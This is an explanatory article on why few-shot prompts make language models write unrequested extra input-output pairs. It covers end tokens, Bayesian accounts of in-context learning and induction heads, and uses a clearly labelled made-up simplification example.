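# Why few-shot prompts can make a language model write further input-output pairs, and how to prevent it

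## What a few-shot prompt is and what a further pair looks like

A few-shot prompt shows a language model several worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, and then gives it one new input, called the query, to treat in the same way. The demonstrations might be English sentences with their French translations, or film titles with one-line summaries. The model's response to the query is the answer. Often the model stops after the answer, but sometimes it writes a good answer and then generates another input of the same kind, usually with its own output. This unrequested addition is a further pair.

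Text simplification, the rewriting of difficult text so that a particular audience can follow it, is a good task for studying the problem because anyone can compare the output with the source sentence by sentence. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, describe its purpose as making complex texts, particularly scientific ones, accessible to people who lack the time or expertise to read them. A good simplification may add material, such as a definition that the source omits but readers outside the field need. In one collection of medical texts, the simplified versions are slightly longer than the originals for this reason. Such additions differ from spurious content, which is output text with no basis in the source at all and includes further input-output pairs.

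### Tokens, generation and the end token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A token is roughly four characters long, according to the manual page for *complete_prompt*, a function that sends prompts to OpenAI's models.

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. After "The nurse checked the patient's blood", the token "pressure" would get a high probability, "sugar" a lower one and "bridge" almost none. Once the software adds "pressure", that word becomes part of the context for the next step, just like the user's words. The same procedure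 produces the answer and whatever comes after it, with no separate stage for answering.

A language model keeps generating tokens until something stops it. The user can cap the number of tokens or name a stop sequence, a string that makes the software halt when the model produces it. The model can also end the text by producing an end token, a special token that marks the end of a document or turn.

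An end token's meaning depends on where it appeared in the model's training text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained the model on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They packed several shorter documents into one sequence and put an end-of-text token between them, so that the model could infer that the documents were unrelated. The token therefore marked the end of a document and did not appear after a finished answer in the middle of one.

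A model can also stop too soon. In the OpenAI forum thread *Empty text in the response from the API after few calls*, a contributor explains that a model built to complete text will return only an end token if the input already looks finished, even if it is a question. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports the same fault in programming tasks. Models often returned empty responses when prompts ended with the marks that close a block of code, and the researchers had to remove those marks by hand to get any code.

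### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may not treat a question as a request, even if it has a great deal of knowledge. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an example in which Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model by the French company Mistral, received a plain instruction to list three causes of the First World War. The model continued the prompt as a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and posting times. According to the same guide, a base model given a list of quiz questions adds more questions.

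*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* includes similar cases from three other base models. The prompt described an overworked student called Clara and asked for an original solution to her problem. Llama-3.1-8B responded with another question about what Clara should do. Gemma-3-12B wrote a note on marking, with partial credit for good ideas, as if the prompt were an exam paper. Both continuations are plausible as text, since exam papers, for example, do include notes on marking.

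An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The responses normally finish with an end token, so the model learns where a response ends as well as what to put in it. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes the result as a model more likely to answer a question directly and to keep to a requested format. Neither is guaranteed, because the training shifts the probabilities of tokens but doesn't change the loop that picks them one after another.

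### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3. The usual way to adapt a language model to a task had been fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. They defined few-shot prompting as giving the model *K* examples of a context and its completion, then one final context for it to complete. *K* was usually between 10 and 100, as many as the model's 2,048-token context window would hold. They separated the examples with one or two line breaks. They called a prompt with a single example "one-shot" and a prompt with an instruction but no examples "zero-shot".

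Demonstrations show the model form as well as content, as one of the GPT-3 tests illustrates. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% right zero-shot, and 86.4% when the prompt contained several passages, each with a blank at the end and the missing word after an arrow. With only one example it got 72.5%, perhaps because, as the GPT-3 paper suggests, the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

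GPT-3 could not have produced a further pair on many of its other tests. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the available answers, so it generated no text. A model needs a stopping point only when it generates text freely, as it must in simplification.

In *BLESS*, Kew, Chi and colleagues (2023) tested 44 models on simplifying sentences from Wikipedia, news and medical texts, always with three demonstrations. Two of their three prompts set out each pair under fixed labels, or field names, with "Complex:" for the source and "Simple:" for the rewriting. The third worked the examples into running sentences and preserved meaning slightly less well. This is a good practical reason to use the labelled layout, which the example below follows.

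### A constructed example

The prompt and output below are made up. No model produced them, and the studies and the drug merovidine do not exist. The prompt has an instruction, three demonstrations in the style of medical abstracts, and a query from a paper on bridge inspection.

```
Rewrite the original sentence in plain language. Keep the meaning.

Original: Nocturnal enuresis persisted in 14% of participants at twelve-month follow-up.
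Simplified: A year later, 14% of the people in the study still wet the bed.

Original: Adjunctive physiotherapy shortened postoperative length of stay by a mean of 1.8 days.
Simplified: Patients who also had physiotherapy left hospital about two days sooner after their operation.

Original: The intervention group exhibited attenuated glycaemic
variability relative to controls.
Simplified: Blood sugar went up and down less in people who got the
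treatment than in people who did not.

Original: Ultrasonic testing of the bridge revealed subsurface fatigue
cracks in nine girder welds that had passed visual inspection.
Simplified:
```

The prompt ends after the last field name, and the model continues from there. Its full output is below, with a line of dashes added as an annotation.

```
A test with sound waves found hidden cracks in nine of the bridge's
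welds. Inspectors had looked at these welds and found nothing wrong.
------------------------ the answer ends here ------------------------

Original: Merovidine therapy reduced the incidence of hospitalisation
for heart failure by 23% over 24 months.
Simplified: Over two years, people who took merovidine were 23% less
likely to go to hospital with heart failure.
```

The text above the dashes is what the user wanted. It keeps the number of welds, explains the ultrasonic test in ordinary words and adds nothing of substance. Below the dashes, the model invented a new "Original:" sentence, the fifth in the combined text, and simplified it. The invented sentence takes its subject from the medical demonstrations, not the query, and has the figures and clipped tone of a real abstract. Its simplification is also faithful, so a check that compared only those two lines would find no fault.

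A person reading this output would probably see at once what had happened, but a program may not. Suppose a publisher runs several hundred abstracts through the prompt, and its script saves each whole output as the paper's plain-language summary. The record for the bridge paper would then include a claim that a drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. A search of the collection for heart failure would return this paper, and anyone who quoted its summary would attribute a clinical result to a civil engineering paper.

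A slightly more sophisticated script that keeps only the text after the last "Simplified:" in the output could do more damage, because it would discard the correct answer and save only the drug claim.

Vendeville and colleagues collected errors from real simplification systems. In some of the outputs, the model adds another question, source text or answer, and they define and count these as a separate category. They warn that failures to keep to the expected format can break the programs that read the output or cause further errors in later steps.

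### Early reports, and later ones

Users of GPT-3 ran into further pairs early on. One newcomer to OpenAI's developer forum described a prompt with two complete pairs, labelled "Prompt:" and "Output:", followed by a third "Prompt:" with its "Output:" left blank for the model. GPT-3 filled in the third output, then started a new line with "Prompt:" and made up a fourth input. The user asked whether there was a clean way to get only the third output, or whether they had to write code to extract it and ignore the rest.

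In another thread on the forum, *How to limit the response to only one complete result?*, the demonstrations were four films, each with a sarcastic one-line summary, and the query was *Pretty Woman*. GPT-3 summarised it, then added *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Deadpool* and *Dr. Strangelove*, each with a summary in the same voice. The added films are real, so they wouldn't mislead readers as the invented drug trial could, but the user had asked only for *Pretty Woman*. The user had already tried limiting the length of the output, but this cut answers off in the middle.

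OpenAI replaced the original GPT-3 base models with newer completion models on January 4, 2024. Most people now use instruction-tuned models through a chat window and may never see a further pair. Researchers still use base models, though, sometimes because they are less polished. The *Guide* for QSTN, software that gives survey questions to language models, suggests running base models alongside instruction-tuned ones, since other researchers have found that base models often match human responses better. In the guide's own trial, Qwen3-0.6B-Base was given a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four options. Instead of choosing one, it continued the description of the survey with a remark about percentages.

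Researchers who test models on standard question sets see further pairs much like those the forum users saw. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) used few-shot prompts for its base models, with a question, some reasoning and an answer in each demonstration. Some models answered the question and went on to answer subsequent ones, so the researchers set stop sequences to cut them off. They report this behavior in "some models, particularly base models", which does not rule out instruction-tuned models.

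## Why another pair is the likely next text

A few-shot prompt gives a model considerable evidence that another input-output pair will follow its answer. A model that predicts text well and has had no training in when to stop will therefore probably write one.

### One product for the whole text

An autoregressive model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

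```
P(x1, x2, ..., xT) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × ... × P(xT | x1, ..., xT-1)
```

Suppose that a prompt takes up the first 200 tokens and the answer the next 30. The user wrote the prompt and the model generates the rest, but the product of conditional token probabilities has the same kind of factor at positions 200, 230 and 231. The formula therefore doesn't mark position 230, where the user knows that the task ends.

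The end token is only one more candidate at every step. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* includes a proof that choosing among all the candidates at once is equivalent to choosing in two stages. The model first either stops, with the probability of the end token, or continues. If it continues, it picks an ordinary token, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. If the end token has a probability of 0.1 and a blank line 0.6, the model stops one time in ten, and otherwise writes the blank line with probability 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A model can therefore be described as "deciding to stop", even if the network has no separate part for the decision. Sampling settings also affect whether the text can end. The experiments in the same paper drew only from the 100 most probable tokens, so an end token ranked 101st could not have ended the text.

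In the constructed example about the bridge, the answer closes with a full stop. The model could then produce the end token, a blank line followed by a new "Original:", another sentence about the bridge, or a comment, perhaps on the wording. Comments are more common with instruction-tuned models. When the same researchers gave such models an unfinished sentence to complete, they sometimes remarked on the scene or offered to elaborate.

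The layout of the prompt makes the blank line very likely. "Original:" comes straight after each of the prompt's four blank lines, and "Simplified:" follows each "Original:" sentence. Once the model has produced a blank line, the rest of the pair is almost certain to follow, so the chance of another pair is close to the chance of that blank line.

### Counting the evidence in the prompt

A prompt with *k* demonstrations and a query contains *k* finished simplifications. "Original:" follows each one, including the last, because the query comes next. In the usual layout, the text never ends after a simplification, since a prompt that ended there would have no query.

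A toy model shows how much this evidence might weigh. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements of any language model. Let θ be the chance that another pair follows a finished simplification, and let the text end otherwise. Before reading the prompt, the toy model treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *k* continuations and no endings, Bayes' rule gives θ the density (*k* + 1)θ^*k*, which leans towards 1. The chance of a further pair is the average of θ under that density:

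```
P(at least 1 further pair)  = (k + 1) / (k + 2)
P(at least m further pairs) = (k + 1) / (k + 1 + m)
```

With three demonstrations, the chance of a further pair is 4/5. The second formula follows from the first because each invented pair becomes part of the context and counts as one more continuation. After one invented pair, the chance of another is therefore 5/6, so the chance of at least two is 4/5 × 5/6 = 4/6.

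| Demonstrations (*k*) | At least 1 further pair | At least 2 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When *k* is 3 and the software samples at random, one output in five stops where the user wants it to. If the software always takes the more probable option, the toy model never stops, because the probability of continuing starts at 0.80 and rises with every pair. Only a length cap or a stop sequence would then end the output.

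Plain frequency counting would put the chance of an ending lower still, at zero, because the prompt contains none. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) compared language models' predictions on sequences of symbols with those of Bayesian prediction and frequency counting, mostly using Qwen2.5 models. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially after few examples. After a single symbol, the models gave symbols that had not yet appeared a combined probability of up to 0.68. A model can likewise give some probability to an ending that the prompt never shows.

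An ending may keep little probability after a long run of pairs. When the context held 256 symbols, the models put more than 99.9% of their probability on the permitted symbols, leaving less than 0.1% for everything else, including the end token. The toy model would still give an ending about 0.4% at that length. The comparison is loose, though, because a string of digits has no finished answer after which a text would naturally stop.

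### What the toy model leaves out

The biggest omission is what the model learned in pretraining about how long such lists run. A uniform prior is equivalent to one earlier continuation and one earlier ending, but a real model has been trained on many quizzes, glossaries, phrasebooks and exercise sheets. If that training were equivalent to one continuation and nine endings, three demonstrations would raise the chance of a further pair only to 4/13, or 0.31. With nine continuations and one ending, the chance would be 12/13, or 0.92. The same prompt can therefore produce very different results in two models, and with only a few demonstrations, the prior may well matter more than the number of demonstrations.

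Real lists also don't have the same chance of ending at every item. A quiz often has ten questions, and a heading such as "Four examples" would make an ending after the fourth pair much more likely. The toy model doesn't account for the prompt's wording, including its heading and instruction. It also leaves out comments and added sentences, which take probability from both of its options.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) used biased coins to test whether language models update as the toy does, with the same uniform prior as its reference. The tests put a series of flips in the prompt and measured the probabilities the models gave to heads and tails for the next one. All the models favoured heads before any flips were in the prompt. A sentence stating the coin's bias had little effect on base models, which still gave heads about 60–80%. But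 flips in the prompt moved them towards the right figure, with a clear improvement after only three.

In another test, the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 flips. The models adapted faster than plain Bayesian updating would, as if older flips counted for less. For each model, Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence at each new flip. The factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

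Putting those discounts into the toy model with three demonstrations raises the chance of a further pair from 0.80 to 0.83 and 0.95. The discount lowers the probability of an ending that comes from the prior, and the prompt contains no endings to raise it again. Researchers have seen the instruction-tuned model write further pairs less readily than the base model, whereas the toy model, taken literally, predicts the reverse. The likely reason is that training a model to stop after a response changes the prior far more than the discount does. The coin tests can't settle this, because Gupta and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to one, which removes the end token from the comparison.

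Base models usually do stop eventually. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* reports on 100 outputs sampled for each of 100 prompts per task, across mathematics, coding, stories and sentence completion. The highest share of outputs that reached the 4,000-token cap without an end token was 4.3% for a base model and 0.12% for an instruction-tuned model. These figures don't show how many outputs stopped right after the answer, because 4,000 tokens leave room for dozens of further pairs.

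### Why the invented source is unrelated to the query

The answer and the further pair depend on the context in different ways. When the model writes the answer, the query is already there, and a good simplification has to match it. When the model writes a new "Original:", no given text constrains what the sentence is about. The probability of the new pair splits into two factors:

```
P(new source, new simplification | context)
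   = P(new source | context) × P(new simplification | new source, context)
```

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, draw the same distinction: given a set of pairs, a model can generate a whole new pair or predict only the output for a given input. Users of few-shot prompts want only the output, but after the model has written it, no given input is left, so continuing the pattern means writing a new pair.

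The model then writes a new source of whatever kind the context suggests. *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (2025) describes generation from examples as sampling a new item from the same distribution as the examples. In the bridge prompt, three of the four sources are findings from medical research, so another medical finding is a reasonable guess. The subject also changes every time, from bedwetting to physiotherapy to blood sugar to bridges, so a second sentence about girder welds would break the pattern. The same thing happened with the film prompt on OpenAI's forum, where the model added other films after *Pretty Woman* and wrote nothing more about that one.

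The second factor explains why the invented simplification can be faithful to its invented source. By the time the model writes the simplification, that source is in the context and constrains the wording as firmly as a real one would. If the query is empty or cut off, the problem starts earlier, because the model has little or no source even for its first answer.

If the user takes all the demonstrations from one abstract, the context suggests a much narrower source. The "Original:" that the model invents may then share the query's subject and appear to come from the same paper, which makes it harder to notice even though there is no more evidence for it.

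### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The toy model has one unknown, the chance of continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to the whole task. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to work out each document's hidden "concept", such as the usual form of a short biography, because doing so helps predict the next words. The same process would explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, because the examples let the model work out a concept.

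Their example is a list that begins "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In the theory, the model averages its predictions over all possible concepts and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt:

```
P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)
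```

(Xie and colleagues write an integral, since the concepts may form a continuum.) The weights can shift quickly. If every demonstration were ten times as probable under one concept as under another, three demonstrations would multiply the odds in favor of the first concept by 1,000. With enough demonstrations, nearly all the weight falls on the concept they share.

For the proof, Xie and colleagues assumed that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between unseen states and emit a token from each. The joins between examples are a problem because they are improbable in ordinary text. In a real biography, a nationality usually leads to an occupation, but in the prompt, "German" leads to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues treated the delimiter at each join, such as a line break, as a token that only special delimiter states can emit, and assumed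 that no concept makes it much more likely than another does. They could then treat the examples as roughly independent, with a fixed error for each join. The model identifies the right concept if the information inside each example outweighs that error, which is one reason longer examples help.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

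This account explains the answer better than it explains the further pair. Its documents have a fixed length and no end token, and it doesn't predict what follows the output. Taken strictly, the biography concept would favour an occupation such as "physicist" after "Polish", not a new name. The delimiter can't help much, because the theory assumes that it carries little information about the concept. To get a further pair, the inferred concept has to include the layout, so that it becomes "a list of names and nationalities" or "a list of sentences with simplifications". This is a natural extension, because real training text contains many such lists, but it goes beyond what Xie and colleagues proved. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that their result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning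 and Activation Steering* (2025) nevertheless extends the account by applying inference over hidden concepts to large models in practical settings.

### How Bayesian the models really are

Falck and colleagues raised the main objection, and their test resembles the present problem because they let models go on generating items. If the order of the items doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means that items the model generates must not change its later predictions on average, since they contain no new information. The toy model has this property. Its chance of continuing is 0.80, and would become 5/6 after a continuation or 4/6 after an ending. Weighting these by 0.80 and 0.20 gives 0.80 again.

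Language models often failed the test. Given 50 coin-like outcomes in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they often left that range. On numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

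The longer a model continues a pattern, the more likely it is to drop it at some point. If it has a 2% chance of dropping the pattern at each item, the chance that it does so within 50 items is about 64%. A long series of further pairs may therefore turn into something else, even if the first one or two follow the demonstrations closely.

Another objection is that the order of the examples affects a language model's predictions, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor gives the same result for any ordering of independent examples. Xie and colleagues had already found differences of 10–40% in accuracy between orderings in their small models. Chlon and colleagues accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but they measured how much worse the models' predictions were. On two-way outcomes with 256 examples, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5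 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion one, after a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. A model can therefore violate the exact rules and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one output. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. They note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs without reasoning, and did far better when they could reason and run code. That improvement has little bearing on a base model at the end of an answer, because it predicts the next token without first reasoning or running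 code.

The explanation of further pairs still holds despite these objections, because it only requires a model to assign a higher probability to another pair after an unbroken run of pairs, not to perform exact Bayesian inference. The coin and symbol experiments support that kind of response to repetition. A network could produce it with attention heads that copy earlier patterns, without representing a prior. The objections are, however, a reason not to treat 0.80, or any other figure from the toy model, as a forecast for a real system.

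### When the model continues the source instead

A model can also continue too far by adding a sentence that could plausibly come next in the source document. *Overview of the CLEF 2023 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Bertin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a typical fault in the systems entered in a shared task on simplifying scientific abstracts. One abstract, about enlarging images, ended by comparing the authors' methods with conventional ones. A system kept that sentence and added that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems". Elsewhere in the output, it added that the results were inconclusive, which was not in the abstract.

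A model can also add new sentences when its prompt has no demonstrations. The University of Amsterdam's entry used a simplification model based on GPT-2 with no worked examples, and its output for 757 input sentences contained 213 entirely new ones. Here the document itself makes another sentence likely, since a sentence in an abstract usually has another after it. The source also constrains the added sentence, at least loosely, so it tends to stay near the subject and has no field name in front of it. Ermakova and colleagues warn that readers find these sentences very hard to spot for that reason.

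Demonstrations should affect the two faults differently. In the bridge prompt, every demonstrated simplification is a single sentence followed by a blank line, which is evidence that a new pair comes next rather than another sentence. So a prompt that suppresses invented continuations of the source may make further pairs more likely.

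## How the network detects and repeats the pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain components that detect repeated text and make it more likely to repeat again. The best known of these components, the induction head, plausibly explains how the model comes to write "Original:" again after finishing an answer, but it explains much less about the new sentence the model writes next.

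### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads, and each layer usually has several. At every position *i*, a head gives a weight to each position *j* up to and including *i*, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights:

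```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / sum over m ≤ i of exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
output(i)    = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × v_j
```

Here q_i describes what position *i* matches on, k_j describes what position *j* offers for matching, and v_j is the information that *j* passes on. The vectors q and k each have *d* components. (The q stands for "query", which is unrelated to the query in a prompt.) The output changes the vector at position *i*, and later layers use the changed vector.

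After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. If a head adds 2 to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio of that token's probability to any other token's rises by a factor of about 7.4.

### The steps of an induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A has just appeared again.

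1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at B now records that A came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at B and gives that position most of its weight.
3. The induction head copies information about B into the current position, which raises B's logit.

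The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A head passed if, during the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's logit.

The same rule can also make a model's predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they gave more probability to "Dursley".

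### The end of the answer in the bridge example

The bridge prompt contains many such repetitions. The table below lists what followed each token of the layout, up to the end of the model's answer. It counts each word, punctuation mark and line break as one token, and ignores line breaks that only wrap a long sentence.

| Current token | What came next earlier in the text |
|---|---|
| Full stop at the end of a sentence | Blank line (4 times), single line break (4), another sentence (2) |
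| Blank line | "Original" (4) |
| "Original" | ":" (4) |
| ":" | "Nocturnal", "Adjunctive", "The", "Ultrasonic", "Patients", "Blood", "A" (2) |
| Single line break | "Simplified" (4) |

Suppose the model has finished its answer and produced a blank line. The vector at each of the four earlier "Original" tokens encodes that a blank line came just before it. An induction head at the new blank line therefore puts most of its attention weight on those four positions and raises the logit of "Original". The same mechanism then raises the logit of the colon and, after the invented source and a single line break, that of "Simplified".

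The choice at the full stop is less clear, because a head that matched only the full stop would find as many single line breaks after it as blank lines. The earlier label distinguishes the two cases, since a single line break followed each "Original:" sentence and a blank line followed each "Simplified:" sentence.

Some induction heads can use that kind of context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged random tokens in several fixed orders, so that the same token had different successors in different chunks. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the matching chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. Another test used a text that mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate bridge. When the text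 mentioned the Alamo again and stopped after "San", a later head favoured "Antonio", while an early head weighted the two cities about equally. A simplification can be dozens of tokens long, though, so in the earlier bridge example the field name would need to influence a head across more tokens than in these tests.

The context contains no earlier end token for an induction head to promote, and any head that raises the logit of the blank line also lowers the end token's probability.

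### Evidence from training and from removing heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period.

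One-layer models showed neither change, as the theory predicts, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and larger models showed it sooner.

The strongest evidence came from removing attention heads in small models built only from attention layers, where induction heads accounted for almost all of the gain in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such tests for their full-scale models. The evidence there is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Some other development, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, could cause both.

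### Heads that encode the task

The heads that matter most for predicting the 500th token well differ from those that matter most for answering a few-shot prompt correctly. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose combined output works as a compact code for a task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes how adding the antonym vector, for example, can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no antonym demonstrations. Some but not all of these function-vector heads also behave as induction heads on random tokens.

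*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. For the main test, they disabled heads of each type and gave the models 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

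Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads did. When Yin and Steinhardt instead used the measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. They attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to this choice of measure.

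The result is weaker evidence against induction heads where further pairs are concerned, because the accuracy test scores the answer to the query, which usually has to be something new. To start another pair, the model has to reproduce a fixed string that the prompt has already shown several times, which is closer to what induction heads do. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division between the two measures. It also found that the harm from disabling function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from disabling induction heads kept growing later in the text, where a further pair would come.

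Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguished two roles that heads play in classification tasks with eight demonstrations. In a film-review task, for example, some heads push the model towards the permitted labels, "positive" and "negative", and others towards the correct one. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognising the permitted labels, but only at about the top 50% for choosing the correct one. Induction heads therefore seem to contribute more to the form of the response than to its correctness.

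*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some function-vector heads in three Pythia models worked against the correct prediction. Disabling a whole group of these heads at once may therefore hide opposing effects within the group.

### Self-reinforcing repetition

In the previous section's toy calculation, each further pair was more likely than the last. Experiments on repeated sentences show a similar rise in real models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and gave it 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random tokens, each repeated up to 100 times. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than at their first appearance. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they reached a ceiling.

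The probability of a sentence rose faster if it was higher to begin with. This helps to explain why a model gets stuck when the software always picks the most probable token, which tends to produce probable sentences. People rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately, and only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text were immediate repeats.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu et al., 2023) found the effect in much larger models. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. In LLaMA-65B, blocking each token from attending to the one directly before it made the reinforcement about ten times weaker. That fits the first step of an induction head, in which each token receives information about the one before it.

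Induction heads are probably not the only cause. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared Pythia models that fell into a loop after ordinary text with the same models given a prompt that already contained the repeated sequence twice. Probabilities rose with each cycle in both cases, but started much lower when the prompt supplied the repetition. The two cases involved some of the same heads and some different ones. With the repetition in the prompt, some heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model favoured a token that would break the cycle, and these heads grew in number and strength as the cycles continued. During a long run of further pairs, some heads may therefore act increasingly against the pattern even as its overall probability rises.

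### Copying the format and writing new content

A further pair repeats only the field names, with new text after each. Yan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by keeping some tokens of a random sentence fixed and replacing the others each time, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Two fixed tokens were enough to produce reinforcement. When they were adjacent, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance between them in these sentences of five to ten tokens. Larger models showed stronger effects.

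The blank line and "Original" are adjacent in the bridge prompt, so they should form the stronger kind of link. Yan and colleagues also tested a similar link in realistic demonstrations, each with a school mathematics question, a line break, the phrase "Let's think step by step." and a solution. They gradually replaced parts of the demonstrations with random tokens and measured the probability of the phrase. Once they replaced the line break, the probability lost nearly all of the increase that the demonstrations had produced. This is the closest evidence for a line break causing the model to repeat a field name, although the line break in this test was inside a pair.

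In multiple-choice prompts, LLaMA-65B still answered with a letter from A to D when random tokens replaced the questions and option text in the demonstrations. It was much less reliable at this when the option letters or the word "Answer:" varied. The model can therefore repeat a format without meaningful content in the demonstrations, provided the format's fixed parts stay the same.

Exact copying cannot explain what the model writes after the colon. In the table, "Original" and "Simplified" each always follow the same token, but seven different tokens follow the colon. A head that copied one of these and kept copying would reproduce a demonstration, such as the one that starts with "Nocturnal enuresis persisted". It could not produce the invented sentence about merovidine, because that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

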